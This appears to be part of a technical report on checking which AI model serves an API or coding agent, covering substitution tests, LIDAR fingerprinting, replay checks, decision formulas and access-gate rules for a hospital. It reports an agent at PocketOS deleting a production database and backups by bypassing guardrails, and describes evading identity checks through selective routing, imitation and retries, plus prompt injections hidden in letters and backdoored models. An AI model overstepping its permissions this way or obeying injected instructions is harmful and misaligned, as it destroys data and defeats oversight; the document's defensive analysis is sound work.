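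| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

*Chance of detecting 10% substitution with 200 requests, as measured by Mei and colleagues.*

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings, a strong result for a test that uses only text. The three exceptions all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. In the worst case, power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and a substitute writing a quarter of the answers. This is a serious weakness if a gate has to confirm the model's version, because an operator could easily leave an old release running by mistake.

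Mei and colleagues also adapted the rank-based and two-sample tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings. Neither test ever detected 10% substitution in the main short-answer experiments. The adaptations were the team's own, so other versions might do better, but the comparison shows how much power a test can lose when it has to accept normal variation. When the team allowed for less variation by removing the penalty settings from its list of legitimate configurations, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 0.269.

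The choice of which configurations count as legitimate also determines which level of identity the test can support. The list includes some quantised weights, so a pass is evidence for the version but not for the exact weights at 16-bit precision. The team left ten unusual endpoints out of the main false-alarm figures, including one whose provider says it adds its own system prompt. The test flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Refusing access in those cases would be a false refusal if the hospital had approved only the version, but correct if it had approved the full serving configuration.

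An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time, not counting the time to collect the responses. An audit is cheap enough to repeat every day but too slow to run for each records request. A gate would therefore have to rely on an earlier result, and passing an audit of 200 requests yesterday doesn't establish which model will answer the cardiologist at 8:40.

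### Recognising the model behind a coding agent

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the claimed model's weights, which rules out most proprietary models. They also examine text, while an agent's harness affects both what the model sees and what it does next. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a method that identifies the model behind a coding agent from the agent's actions. LIDAR needs earlier recordings of each model from a source the relying party trusts, but not the models' weights.

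LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- **Checking its own work.** The agent fixes a bug in a function that handles blank text. In the second version, the instructions also tell it to run the tests before finishing.
- **Recovering from a failure.** The agent runs some tests, fixes a bug and confirms that the tests pass. In the second version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
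- **Resolving a conflict.** The agent changes how a program handles usernames. In the second version, one of the existing tests contradicts the instructions.

Models can reach the same correct result in noticeably different ways. On the blank-text task, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests, explaining its work along the way.

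The six runs together form one fingerprint. The software converts them into 272 numbers, such as how often the agent ran a test after its last edit, and compares these with the recordings of each known model, allowing for normal variation between runs. The same model behaves differently in different harnesses, so the team recorded each model separately in each harness, with 15 fingerprints (90 runs) per combination.

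The first test of LIDAR covered 24 models from eight families, all of which it had reference recordings for. The second experiment used only 16 of them as registered models, used four others to develop the detector for unknown models, and used the last four only in the final test.

| Harness | Correct match among 24 known models | Registered model correctly accepted | Unknown model wrongly accepted |
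|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.39% | 75.83% | 15.00% |
| OpenHands | 98.89% | 70.83% | 11.67% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.30% | 72.96% | 12.33% |

*LIDAR's results in three coding harnesses.*

The results in the first column look good enough for a gate only if every operator runs a known model. Every fingerprint in that experiment came from a known model, and the software had to choose which one. An operator at a gate may be running a model that nobody has recorded.

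The other two columns are closer to the errors a gate would make. It would turn away the approved model in 24% to 29% of tests, because the software either rejected the fingerprint or matched it to another model. It would also accept an unknown model as one of the registered ones in roughly one in seven to one in nine tests. Some of those matches would be to a registered model other than the one claimed, so the false acceptance rate for a single approved model could be lower.

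A stricter threshold reduces wrong acceptances but rejects the genuine model more often. With a different division of the calibration data, wrong acceptances averaged only 2.50%, but correct acceptances fell to 58.75%, so a gate with that threshold would reject the genuine model about four times in ten.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because all four unseen models came from families already in the collection. A model from an unfamiliar developer might be easier or harder to reject.

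Wang and colleagues describe LIDAR's verdicts as "behavioral evidence, not remote attestation". A match does not show that two models have the same weights, and it does not authenticate the route a request takes. The method also requires the relying party to control the harness, which suits a company that runs its own coding agent on another company's model. A hospital that deals with a finished agent from an outside operator could not use LIDAR in the same way. The team has not tested it with an unknown harness or with agents that switch models between steps.

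The team tested simple attempts to disguise six of the 24 models. When the provider told the model to hide its name, accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.22% to 91.67% in mini-swe-agent. Imitation is a bigger threat because, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite, a provider can tune a cheaper model to pass fingerprint tests. A pass is therefore much better evidence against an honest mistake than against deliberate deception.

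### Replaying recorded work

Zhou proposes a replay check that uses an agent's real work instead of test prompts. The auditor reruns the declared model with the same settings, counts the positions where the old and new outputs have the same character, and divides that count by the length of the longer output. An output passes if the result reaches a chosen threshold.

The check requires access to the genuine model, either as a local copy or through a trusted endpoint. It also requires a true record of the input, because a dishonest operator could otherwise invent an input to fit its output. In Zhou's design, the sender of each request signs a hash of the input, so the receiving agent can't alter the record later.

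If every check passes, the auditor can calculate how often the model in use might still differ from the declared one. Let p be the share of requests on which their outputs would fall below the threshold. The chance of passing n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of passes is very unlikely, so the passes rule out high values of p. With confidence 1 − α, the remaining share is at most

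p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), a model that passes 100 checks has a divergence of at most about 3%, and one that passes 1,000 has at most about 0.3%. A hospital that makes 200 requests a day to a model that has passed 1,000 checks could still receive about four divergent answers a week.

The bound holds only if the checked requests are a random sample of the real ones. An auditor who checked only easy test questions would learn little about difficult patients. The operator must also be unable to tell which requests the auditor will check, and the model must stay the same, because the bound does not cover changes made after the last check.

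A passed check shows only that the two texts are similar. If a summary of 1,000 characters gives a dose of 80 mg instead of 20 mg, it still matches at 99.9% of positions. The hospital should compare doses, allergies and diagnoses separately, and a bank should do the same with payees and amounts.

Identifying a model is harder when inference is non-deterministic, because the genuine model may not reproduce its own output. Zhou sent 100 prompts ten times each to nine models at temperature zero. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its own earlier outputs at 98.7% of positions, GPT-4.1 at 61.7% and Kimi K2.5 at 16.9%. Outputs from different models matched at 11.4% of positions on average.

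A threshold strict enough to keep out substitutes would therefore turn away many genuine models. Zhou suggests a threshold of 10% for prose and says the average match between different models is well below it, but 11.4% is above it. With that threshold, passing the check on a medical summary would be very weak evidence of a model's identity. Zhou's figures imply that even at the threshold that best separated the nine models, the false refusal and false acceptance rates for a single comparison add up to about 43%.

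The bound also requires every check to pass, which is unrealistic if the genuine model sometimes fails. A model that passes 99% of individual checks has only a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row. The auditor could tolerate a few failures, but that would weaken the bound. With five failures in 100 checks, the divergence could be as high as about 10%, compared with 3% with none.

Replay works much better when the model's output is reproducible. Zhou trained hidden harmful behaviours into three open models of seven to nine billion parameters and checked their outputs at temperature zero. Ten checks detected an altered model in about 99% of trials, because the training had also changed its ordinary answers. Relying parties that plan to use replay should therefore choose a model and host with reproducible outputs, and prefer code or structured data to free text.

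When several agents work in sequence, being unable to check one agent's work weakens the evidence for all the agents after it. Suppose one agent extracts the details from an invoice and a second prepares the payment. If nobody can replay the first agent's work, a successful replay of the second agent's work shows only that it correctly handled the details it received. The first agent may have been running the wrong model and passed on a false account number.

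A replay, like a proof of inference, comes too late to protect the patient's record, but a company could still require one before it releases a large payment.

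## How reliable the evidence must be

Any identity evidence can be wrong, so a relying party has to decide how much error it can accept. The answer depends on three quantities:

- p is the chance that a wrong model is running, before anybody looks at the evidence.
- L is the loss the relying party expects if it grants a wrong model access.
- B is the benefit it expects from granting the right model access.

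L is the average loss, not the worst case, and a refusal counts as a loss of zero. In the earlier example, the cheaper model paid 20% of the forged invoices, so letting it handle one for €1,000 has an expected loss of €200.

### The decision formula

Suppose the relying party has looked at the evidence and now puts the chance of a wrong model at q. Granting access is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × B > q × L, which is the same as (1 − q)/q > L/B

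The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the right model is running. If a wrong model would do 500 times as much harm as the right one would do good, those odds must be better than 500 to 1.

Let r be the chance that the approved model passes the check, and f the chance that a wrong model passes. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the earlier odds by r/f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

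(1 − q)/q = (1 − p)/p × r/f

Putting the two together gives the requirement for the evidence:

r/f > (L/B) × p/(1 − p)

If the approved model passes a check 90% of the time and a wrong model passes it 9% of the time, the ratio of their pass rates is 10. If both pass 99% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the check is worthless, even though it almost never rejects the approved model.

### Three permissions for a coding agent

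Suppose a company runs its own coding agent on a model hosted by another firm. It puts p at 1% and values each correctly granted request at $10 of an engineer's time. It expects a wrong model to cost $200 if the request is to edit internal documentation, $5,000 if it is to change an internal tool, and $1,000,000 if it is to work on the live customer database. These figures are invented.

For the documentation, the required ratio is 20 × 1/99, or about 0.2. Even useless evidence has a ratio of 1, so the company needs no evidence. The ratio must exceed about 5 for the internal tool and about 1,010 for the customer database. Even if the check always passes the approved model (r = 100%), a wrong model must pass less than about 0.1% of the time to meet the database requirement.

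LIDAR, the method that identifies a coding agent's model from its actions, has published error rates to try in the formula. In the harness called mini-swe-agent, Wang and colleagues found that it correctly accepted registered models 72.96% of the time and wrongly accepted unregistered ones 12.33% of the time. The ratio is 5.9. The expected value of each request is

(1 − p) × r × B − p × f × L

For the internal tool, this comes to $7.22 − $6.17, a gain of about $1.

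| Loss from a wrong model | Ratio required | Value of granting every request | Value of using the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.2 | +$7.90 | +$6.98 |
| $5,000 | 5.05 | −$40.10 | +$1.06 |
| $1,000,000 | 1,010 | −$9,990.10 | −$1,225.78 |

*Expected value per request with p = 1% and B = $10, using LIDAR's error rates in mini-swe-agent. Refusing every request has a value of zero.*

For the documentation, the test makes the company worse off by 92 cents per request, because it rejects the approved model more often than the small risk justifies. For the database, the company should refuse every request if LIDAR is its only evidence. With these values of p and B, the test is better than both alternatives only when the loss is between about $305 and $5,860.

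The $1 gain for the internal tool is fragile because the calculation assigns no cost to false refusals, which occur at a rate of 27%. If each one wastes more than about $4 of somebody's time, the company would do better not to use the agent for this work. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the test, which takes six agent runs.

A stricter threshold would help here. Averaged over the two other harnesses, LIDAR's standard setting would gain about $0.59 a request, and the stricter setting, with 58.75% correct and 2.50% wrong acceptances, about $4.57. When a wrong model costs 500 times what the right one is worth, it makes sense to tolerate many more false refusals to avoid a few false acceptances. But even the stricter setting would lose about $244 on each request for the database.

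LIDAR's 12.33% rate includes matches to registered models other than the one claimed, so it is an upper bound on the average rate, across the models tested, of matching one claimed identity. If the matches were spread evenly over 16 registered models, the rate would be below 1% for each. They probably aren't, because an unrecorded release is more likely to resemble its own relatives, which are the models an operator would most naturally claim to be running.

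### Estimating the chance of a wrong model

A company can estimate p from its own audits, but it has to correct for their errors. The share of audits that raise an alarm is

p × power + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

If 6% of a company's audits raise an alarm, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 70% power, most of those alarms are false. The share of audits with a real violation, p, is only about 1.5%.

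Published surveys can suggest a starting value for p when a provider is unfamiliar. *One Token Is Enough* cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints departed from the reference weights. That would put p at about 35% and raise the ratio required for the internal tool from 5 to 275. But some of those endpoints may have run quantised copies, which would usually do less damage than a different model. The estimates of p and L have to describe the same kind of wrong model. If there are several kinds, the company can calculate p × f × L for each and add the results.

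The estimates will be rough, and one of the decisions is sensitive to errors in them. If p is 2% instead of 1%, the $1 gain for the internal tool becomes a loss of about $5. The other two decisions are much less sensitive. Unchecked access to the documentation remains worthwhile until p reaches almost 5%, and LIDAR would be good enough for the database only if p were below about 0.006%.

A gate can also raise p. Once access to something valuable depends on a model's name, operators that would fail the requirement have a reason to claim that name. An estimate of p from before the gate existed may therefore be too low.

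Signatures and attestations have no published false acceptance rate of this kind, but the formula still applies. A valid signed statement still passes after an operator swaps the model, so its ratio against such a swap is about 1. An attestation that covers the weights would detect the swap unless the operator had defeated the hardware or the company had approved the wrong hash. If such a failure lets through one wrong model in 1,000, the ratio cannot exceed 1,000, even though the chance of forging the signature is far smaller.

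### Deliberate impostors and repeated attempts

A test's average error rate is a reasonable guide to how well it catches accidental model substitutions, provided that the models used to measure the rate resemble the ones that might be substituted by mistake. The rate is a poor guide when the substitution is deliberate, because a dishonest operator can privately run a public test on many models and present the one that passes most often.

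LIDAR's rate is an average over four unregistered models, and Wang and colleagues do not give separate rates. If one model had caused all the wrong acceptances, it would have passed about 49% of its tests, and the ratio against it would be only 1.5. A gate needs the rate for the best impostor an operator could find, so a relying party should ask for each model's results.

A dishonest operator may not need a substitute that imitates the genuine model well. If it recognises LIDAR's tasks and sends them to the genuine model, it will pass as often as an honest operator does, so the ratio is 1. Wang and colleagues say that their robustness experiments do not cover such selective routing or targeted imitation.

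Retries cause further trouble. If each attempt is independent, a model that passes 12.33% of the time will pass at least once in five attempts with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.1233)⁵ = 48%

With five attempts, the approved model would pass 99.9% of the time, which solves the problem of false refusals. But the ratio drops from 5.9 to 2.1, which is too low for the internal tool. If a company lets operators retry until they pass, the check only delays them.

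The certification rules for fingerprint readers and face recognition already account for this. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that sets login standards. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) measures errors per transaction, which includes every attempt the device allows before it accepts or rejects the person. It applies the formula above to people who register several fingers, since each finger gives an impostor another chance to match. The error rates for an identity gate should likewise cover everything an operator may try before the gate locks it out.

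### Why several tests may be little better than one

Requiring several passes could strengthen weak evidence. If LIDAR's errors were independent from one test to the next, two passes would have a ratio of 35 and four passes about 1,226. Four passes would then be enough for the customer database, although the approved model would pass all four tests only 28% of the time.

However, errors often have a common cause. Suppose that 12.33% of wrong models behave so much like the approved one that they always pass, and that all the others always fail. Four tests would then have the same false acceptance rate as one. Repetition reduces the errors that come from random variation between runs, but not those that come from a lasting resemblance between two models.

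*One Token Is Enough* measured how much extra testing of the same kind helps. Its method is to ask an endpoint for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and compare the spread of answers with that of the claimed model. Each question in each language counts as one cell. With eight cells, or about 120 requests, and the threshold set so that the false acceptance and false refusal rates were equal, both were 10.6%. A majority vote of five independent tests with that error rate would be wrong about 1% of the time, but using the full set of 40 cells, five times as many, lowered the rate only to 7.3%. A likely reason is that closely related models give similar answers in many cells.

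Serving configuration can also produce shared errors that make genuine models fail the test. *One Token Is Enough* compared 34 pairs in which two providers served the same model, and 10 pairs differed so much that they looked like different models. If the provider's software is the cause, a genuine model that fails the test will probably fail it again, and allowing another attempt won't help.

A company gains more by combining kinds of evidence that fail for different reasons. If it requires both a valid attestation and matching outputs, an attacker with a stolen hardware key must also imitate the approved model's outputs. Even then, the company should look for a shared weakness before it multiplies the ratios. If staff took both the approved hash and the reference outputs from the same mislabelled file, the wrong model would pass both checks.

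### How many trials an error rate needs

A vendor may claim a false acceptance rate of 0.1% after 100 tests without an error. That record supports only a rate below about 3% at 95% confidence, by the same formula as for replay checks. To support 0.1%, the vendor needs about 3,000 independent trials without a false acceptance. For LIDAR, that would mean 18,000 agent runs on wrong models. Wang and colleagues used 12,960 runs to evaluate it on all 24 models in three harnesses. A false refusal rate takes far fewer trials to establish because the acceptable rate is higher. For example, 59 trials without a refusal support a rate below 5%.

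A check that only just meets the requirement will usually fail a test of this size. A check with a true false-acceptance rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a false acceptance. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below its limits for the same reason.

A large number of trials is also less informative if they all involve the same few models. Three thousand runs of LIDAR's four unregistered models would give precise rates for those four but little evidence about a fifth. Biometric testers face the same problem with people. When the FIDO Alliance has a laboratory confirm a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, it requires 245 test subjects, and the laboratory compares each person's stored attempts with other people's records. A tester of models could similarly record many models once and compare every recording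 with every other model. However, comparisons that share a model are not fully independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate trials.

The tester must also report both error rates at the same fixed threshold. Otherwise, a vendor could quote the false acceptance rate from a strict setting and the false refusal rate from a lenient one, though no real gate would achieve both.

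### The standard for biometrics

Fingerprint and face recognition raise much the same problem as a behavioural test. A sensor takes a noisy measurement, software compares it with a stored reference, and somebody has to choose a threshold. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate, meaning the rate at which comparisons wrongly accept an impostor, of 1 in 10,000 or better. They also say the approved person should fail less than 5% of the time. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that the previous limit for false matches was 1 in 1,000 and that better technology made the stricter one possible.

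A system that just met both figures would have a ratio of 9,500, enough for the customer database in the example. LIDAR's false acceptance rate in mini-swe-agent is more than 1,200 times the biometric limit. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because LIDAR's figure counts a match to any registered model, but correcting for that would probably reduce the gap by far less than a factor of 1,200.

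The biometric limit applies to "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own finger or face and hope for a match. NIST treats prepared fakes, such as a mask or a copied fingerprint, separately, and recommends that fewer than 7% of them succeed, which is 700 times the zero-effort limit. Published error rates for behavioural tests mostly cover zero-effort cases too, in which the wrong model has not been prepared to pass as the right one. A relying party that expects deception should assume a much higher error rate.

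Both sets of rules also limit averaging, so that a good average over many easily detected impostors cannot hide one that usually gets through. NIST requires the false match rate for every demographic group, and the FIDO Alliance sets a limit for each type of fake.

NIST also limits the number of failed attempts. A system with protection against fakes may allow ten consecutive failures, then must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt and disable the biometric after 100. Without that protection, the limits are five and 50. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, an impostor making 100 independent attempts would get in only about 1% of the time.

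Despite these strict figures, NIST accepts a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a security key or a phone that holds a secret. This is partly because the false match rate does not account for active impersonation, and because faces and fingerprints are not secret. Both reasons apply to a model's behaviour, which anyone with an account can study and try to imitate. An identity gate that followed NIST's approach would use a behavioural test only to supplement a signature, attestation or proof. NIST also requires an alternative to the biometric for every user. At a gate, that could be a staff member who reviews the request when the approved model fails its test.

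### Risk-adaptive access control

Access control has mostly used yes-or-no conditions, but an older line of work deals with acting under uncertainty. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* describes a design for sharing classified military information. Ordinary rules bar anyone without the right clearance, even when withholding the information would do more harm than sharing it.

In this design, software estimates the risk of each request from the people, equipment and surroundings involved, and compares it with a policy. If the risk is acceptable, the policy may still require evidence that the person needs the information. If the risk is too high, the policy can let an urgent need outweigh it, for example when troops are under fire. The software then records the decision to improve later estimates. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* lists the strength of the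 authentication method as one of the inputs. Evidence of a model's identity could be another.

An urgent need raises B in the decision formula. If the internal tool had failed and a quick repair were worth $1,000 instead of $10, the required ratio would fall from 5 to 0.05, and the company could grant access without checking the model. The company should judge the urgency itself, since a dishonest operator would call every request urgent.

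*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) defines risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its value, and divides the scale into bands. Software allows requests below a lower boundary and refuses those above an upper one. In between, it allows access with safeguards, such as closer logging or running the program in isolation. This middle band suits identity evidence because a safeguard can reduce the loss and therefore the evidence required. If giving the agent a copy of the customer database without the personal details cut the loss from $1,000,000 to $5,000, the required ratio would fall from 1,010 to 5.

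Cheng and colleagues also suggest giving each user a risk budget, like a credit card limit. In the internal-tool example, a model that passes LIDAR still has a 0.17% chance of being the wrong one, so each granted request has an expected loss of $8.52. If the company charged that full amount to a monthly budget of $1,000, the team could make about 117 such requests before it needed better evidence or a manager's approval.

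One objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Cheng and colleagues accept this but argue that every access policy is a guess about the future, and that a fixed rule hides the guess. Their argument is persuasive when the estimates differ widely between permissions, as in the coding-agent example, where each loss is at least 25 times the previous one. But when a decision depends on whether p is 1% or 2%, the company should get better evidence or reduce the permission.

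*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents. In the paper's system, a language model drafts the permissions for a new task, scores the task's risk and estimates its own uncertainty. A person must approve the request if either score exceeds its threshold. The example thresholds are 8 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 out of 1 for uncertainty.

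A gate could use doubt about the model's identity in the same way, but separate thresholds don't fit the decision formula well. A request that scored 7.9 for risk and 0.59 for uncertainty would go through automatically, while one that scored 1 and 0.61 would wait for a person. Multiplying the probability by the loss, as Cheng and colleagues do, correctly ranks the first request as more dangerous. Fleming and colleagues also support their proposal with only two worked scenarios and no experiments, and they leave the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates to future work.

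*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tracks risk over a whole task. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker's hidden instruction makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. The software counts an agent's tool calls, its write and execute calls, and its tokens, and intervenes when a count exceeds the 95th percentile of past tasks of the same kind. It also enforces limits stated in the user's request. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the software cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%.

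The restart example also matters for a gate, even though *RATION* does not check the model's identity. If one identity check covers a whole session, L should include everything a wrong model could do in that session. A wrong model with access to 10,000 patient records might do far more than 10,000 times the harm it could do with one.

Du and colleagues trace risk-based access control to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, and say that adoption has been limited since then. They suggest that older methods were good enough for human users. Those methods may not be good enough for agents, which act faster and in longer sequences. But organisations have little experience of running risk-based access control to draw on when they build a new identity gate.

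### Requirements for an audit and a gate

The same reasoning gives a lower requirement for an audit. Suppose that investigating an alarm costs $2,000 and that finding a real substitution recovers $20,000. With p at 1%, an alarm is worth investigating if it is at least about ten times as likely with a wrong model as with the right one. A test with 70% power and a 5% false-alarm rate meets this requirement because its alarms are 14 times as likely with a wrong model, even though only about one alarm in eight would be genuine.

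Missing a substitution is also less serious for an auditor if the substitution continues, because later audits can catch it. Three independent audits, each with 70% power, would detect a lasting substitution 97% of the time.

A gate also has far less time. According to *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, access decisions must be instantaneous, with few exceptions.

| Requirement | Retrospective audit | Identity gate |
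|---|---|---|
| Wrong model passes | Tolerable if a later audit is likely to catch it in time | Rare enough to satisfy the decision formula, counting all permitted retries; below 0.1% in the database example |
| Right model fails | 5% or more can be acceptable if staff can retest | A few percent at most for routine work, with another route for the approved model |
| Delay | Days or weeks, but within the time for a remedy | Usually seconds, and always before the data leaves or the action happens |
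| Coverage | A random sample, with usable logs for the rest | Every request whose permission depends on the model |
| Resistance to deception | The operator cannot tell which requests the auditor will test, or alter the logs | The check works against an operator that expects it, picks its best impostor and tries to route around it |

*What each kind of check requires of its evidence.*

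## Writing, enforcing and testing the access rule

The hospital's policy service can enforce only written rules, so before the first request arrives, the hospital has to specify what evidence each permission needs and what happens when the evidence falls short. Suppose the same agent submits a request at 8:40 one morning to read the patient's cardiology record, and another at 8:50 to cut the dose of a heart drug from 10 mg to 5 mg.

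### One rule for reading and another for prescribing

In the rule below, the verifier is the software that checks identity evidence for the policy service.

```
FOR EVERY REQUEST
  Refuse unless all of these are true:
    the user is treating this patient
    the user has delegated this task to this agent
    the host has a contract that covers patient data
  If identity evidence is missing or too old:
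    ask once for new evidence and wait up to 5 seconds

READ THE CARDIOLOGY RECORD
  Identity level:     exact weights plus serving configuration
  Accepted evidence:  hardware attestation that covers both
  Maximum age:        15 minutes
  If the evidence
    meets the rule:     GRANT, encrypted for the attested machine
    is weak:            REDACT
    is still missing:   REFUSE
    is contradictory, or shows an unapproved model:
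                        REFUSE and alert security staff
  If the verifier is down:
    rely on the last result until it is 15 minutes old,
    then REFUSE

CHANGE A PRESCRIPTION
  Identity level:     the same, for every model whose output
                      the order uses
  Accepted evidence:  hardware attestation, plus a signed
                      statement that the model wrote this order
  Maximum age:        15 minutes for the attestation;
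                      a new statement for each order
  If the evidence
    meets the rule:     HUMAN APPROVAL
    is weak or still missing:
                        READ-ONLY
    is contradictory, or shows an unapproved model:
                        REFUSE, end the session, alert staff
  If the verifier is down:
    READ-ONLY
```

The time limits are invented, and the right ones depend on how easily the host can change the model while it runs. The first three conditions don't concern the model. They are needed even when the model is genuine, because the clinician may still lack access rights or the host may have no contract.

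Evidence is weak if it is genuine and current but supports less than the rule requires, such as a signed statement that names only the model's version. It is contradictory if two genuine items can't both be true. For example, the host's statement may name one version while the attested hash belongs to another. The policy service shouldn't resolve the conflict by accepting the stronger item. Often somebody has forgotten to renew the statement after an upgrade, but a deliberate substitution could produce the same mismatch. The hospital should also treat a recent failed audit as contradictory evidence.

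The rule for prescriptions is stricter because a wrong order can hurt the patient. A host could attest to the approved model at 8:40 and use another one at 8:50, so the rule also requires a statement that covers the order itself, like the one Duddu and He's system signs for each call. Even when the evidence is complete, the cardiologist has to sign the order, because the approved model can misread a blood test.

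Research on agents that run computer networks and cloud services gives some support for separating the two permissions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) defines each level of autonomy by three things: the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. The paper reports fairly strong evidence that such agents can help with reading and diagnosis, and much less complete evidence for letting them change a configuration. It also separates drafting a change from applying it. In the hospital's rule, READ-ONLY means the agent can still draft the order, using whatever records the reading rule lets it see, but cannot submit it.

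### Choosing what happens when evidence falls short

| Result | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The evidence meets the rule | The approved model can still be wrong |
| Redact | The task needs only part of the data | The missing part may matter |
| Read-only | The main danger is the action, and the host may hold the data | Somebody has to carry out the action |
| Human approval | A person can judge the request in the time available | People who see too many requests stop reading them |
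| Refuse | The harm is permanent and no safeguard reduces it enough | Staff do the work by hand or look for a way around the gate |

*Possible results of an access request.*

Redaction limits what a wrong model could leak, but it doesn't improve the summary's accuracy and may reduce it. Some antipsychotic drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, so a cardiology summary that omits psychiatric prescriptions could be dangerous. The hospital could remove the patient's name, address and old correspondence but keep the full list of medicines, and label the summary as written by an unconfirmed model.

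Sending every doubtful case to a person for approval is less safe than it looks. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that relying too heavily on human approval leads to consent fatigue. Attackers already exploit this fatigue by sending login prompts one after another until the user taps "allow". In one harness, LIDAR failed to accept the approved model in about 27% of tests. At that rate, a hospital with 200 requests a day would send about 54 of them to a person.

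The question also has to be one the person can answer. A cardiologist can't tell whether a model is genuine, so a message asking her to allow an unverified model is nearly useless. But she can judge whether 5 mg is the right dose if the screen shows the current prescription and the latest blood results beside the order.

When the verifier is down, the gate must either refuse or allow requests by default. A verifier that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, which would affect about 73 of the hospital's requests. Allowing requests during an outage lets a dishonest operator get in by overloading the verifier, while refusing them means that a fault in one piece of software stops every agent in the building.

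With no new evidence, the loss formula reduces to whether the request would be worth granting unchecked. Small payments to known suppliers would pass, but prescription changes would not. Reading the record falls in between, and a check result from ten minutes ago is still some evidence, so the example rule keeps using the result until it is 15 minutes old.

If the system refuses the agent, the cardiologist can still open the record herself, and HIPAA's Security Rule already requires hospitals to have a procedure for reaching patient data in an emergency. An emergency override should therefore give access to the clinician but not to the agent. If it also let the agent in, staff would soon use it to get their summaries back.

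### Keeping the decision outside the model

Putting the rule in the agent's system prompt would not create a gate, because the rule would work only if the model followed it. A substituted model might ignore the prompt, and the approved model might obey a hidden instruction in a referral letter instead. The model's answer can also vary from one run to the next, so nobody could test the rule properly.

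IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a case from May involving PocketOS, a software company. An agent doing a routine task ran into mismatched credentials and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent could bypass the guardrails because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. If this was the approved model, an identity check would not have prevented the deletion, but a separate service that held the deletion rights and asked a person first might have.

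NIST has made this separation part of its advice. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles with three co-authors on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them in groups:

- Each agent has its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
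- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved as the stakes rise.
- What an agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, covers its actions.

NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and expects organisations to combine the tenets. Biometric Update gives the example of a confused deputy attack, in which someone without access tricks a program that has legitimate access into using it for them. Stopping this attack takes four of the measures together. In the hospital, a referral letter might contain a hidden instruction to email the record to a stranger. Delegation limits the agent to what the cardiologist has authorised, and least privilege means that it has no email tool if the task doesn't need one. Policy separation keeps the access rule out of the text that the model reads. Deterministic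 decisions mean that the same request always gets the same answer, however persuasive the letter is.

The example rule fits these tenets, but Biometric Update's summary includes no check on which model an agent runs. A relying party that cares about the model has to add that condition itself.

NIST may still address the point. The tenets belong to a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example systems with commercial products. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the February paper that started the project, asked which metadata is essential for identifying an agent, and a model version would be an obvious candidate. According to Biometric Update, the paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and it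 plans a practice guide with working examples. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, invites comments on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

### KedgeFlow and permission for one exact action

A rule that simply answers yes or no leaves a gap between the decision and the action. The cardiologist might approve a dose of 5 mg, and the agent might then submit 50 mg. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, describe a design that closes this gap by issuing a signed permission, called a grant, for one exact action. They wrote it for agents that manage computer systems. Applied to the prescription, it would work like this:

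1. **Proposal.** The agent proposes the change. The software fixes the patient, the drug, the new dose and the version of the prescription, say version 7, so that nobody can alter them later.
2. **Evidence.** An admission controller works out what the policy requires for this proposal and compares it with the evidence manifest, the collection of statements that support the request. If something is missing, the controller asks for it. If the evidence violates a requirement, it refuses.
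3. **Certificate and grant.** The controller issues a certificate containing H(q) and H(W), which are hashes of the proposal q and the manifest W. A separate service then signs the grant for this action alone.
4. **Claim.** The agent presents the grant to a gateway, which compares it with the request and marks it as used in a shared store. Two simultaneous requests cannot both claim it.
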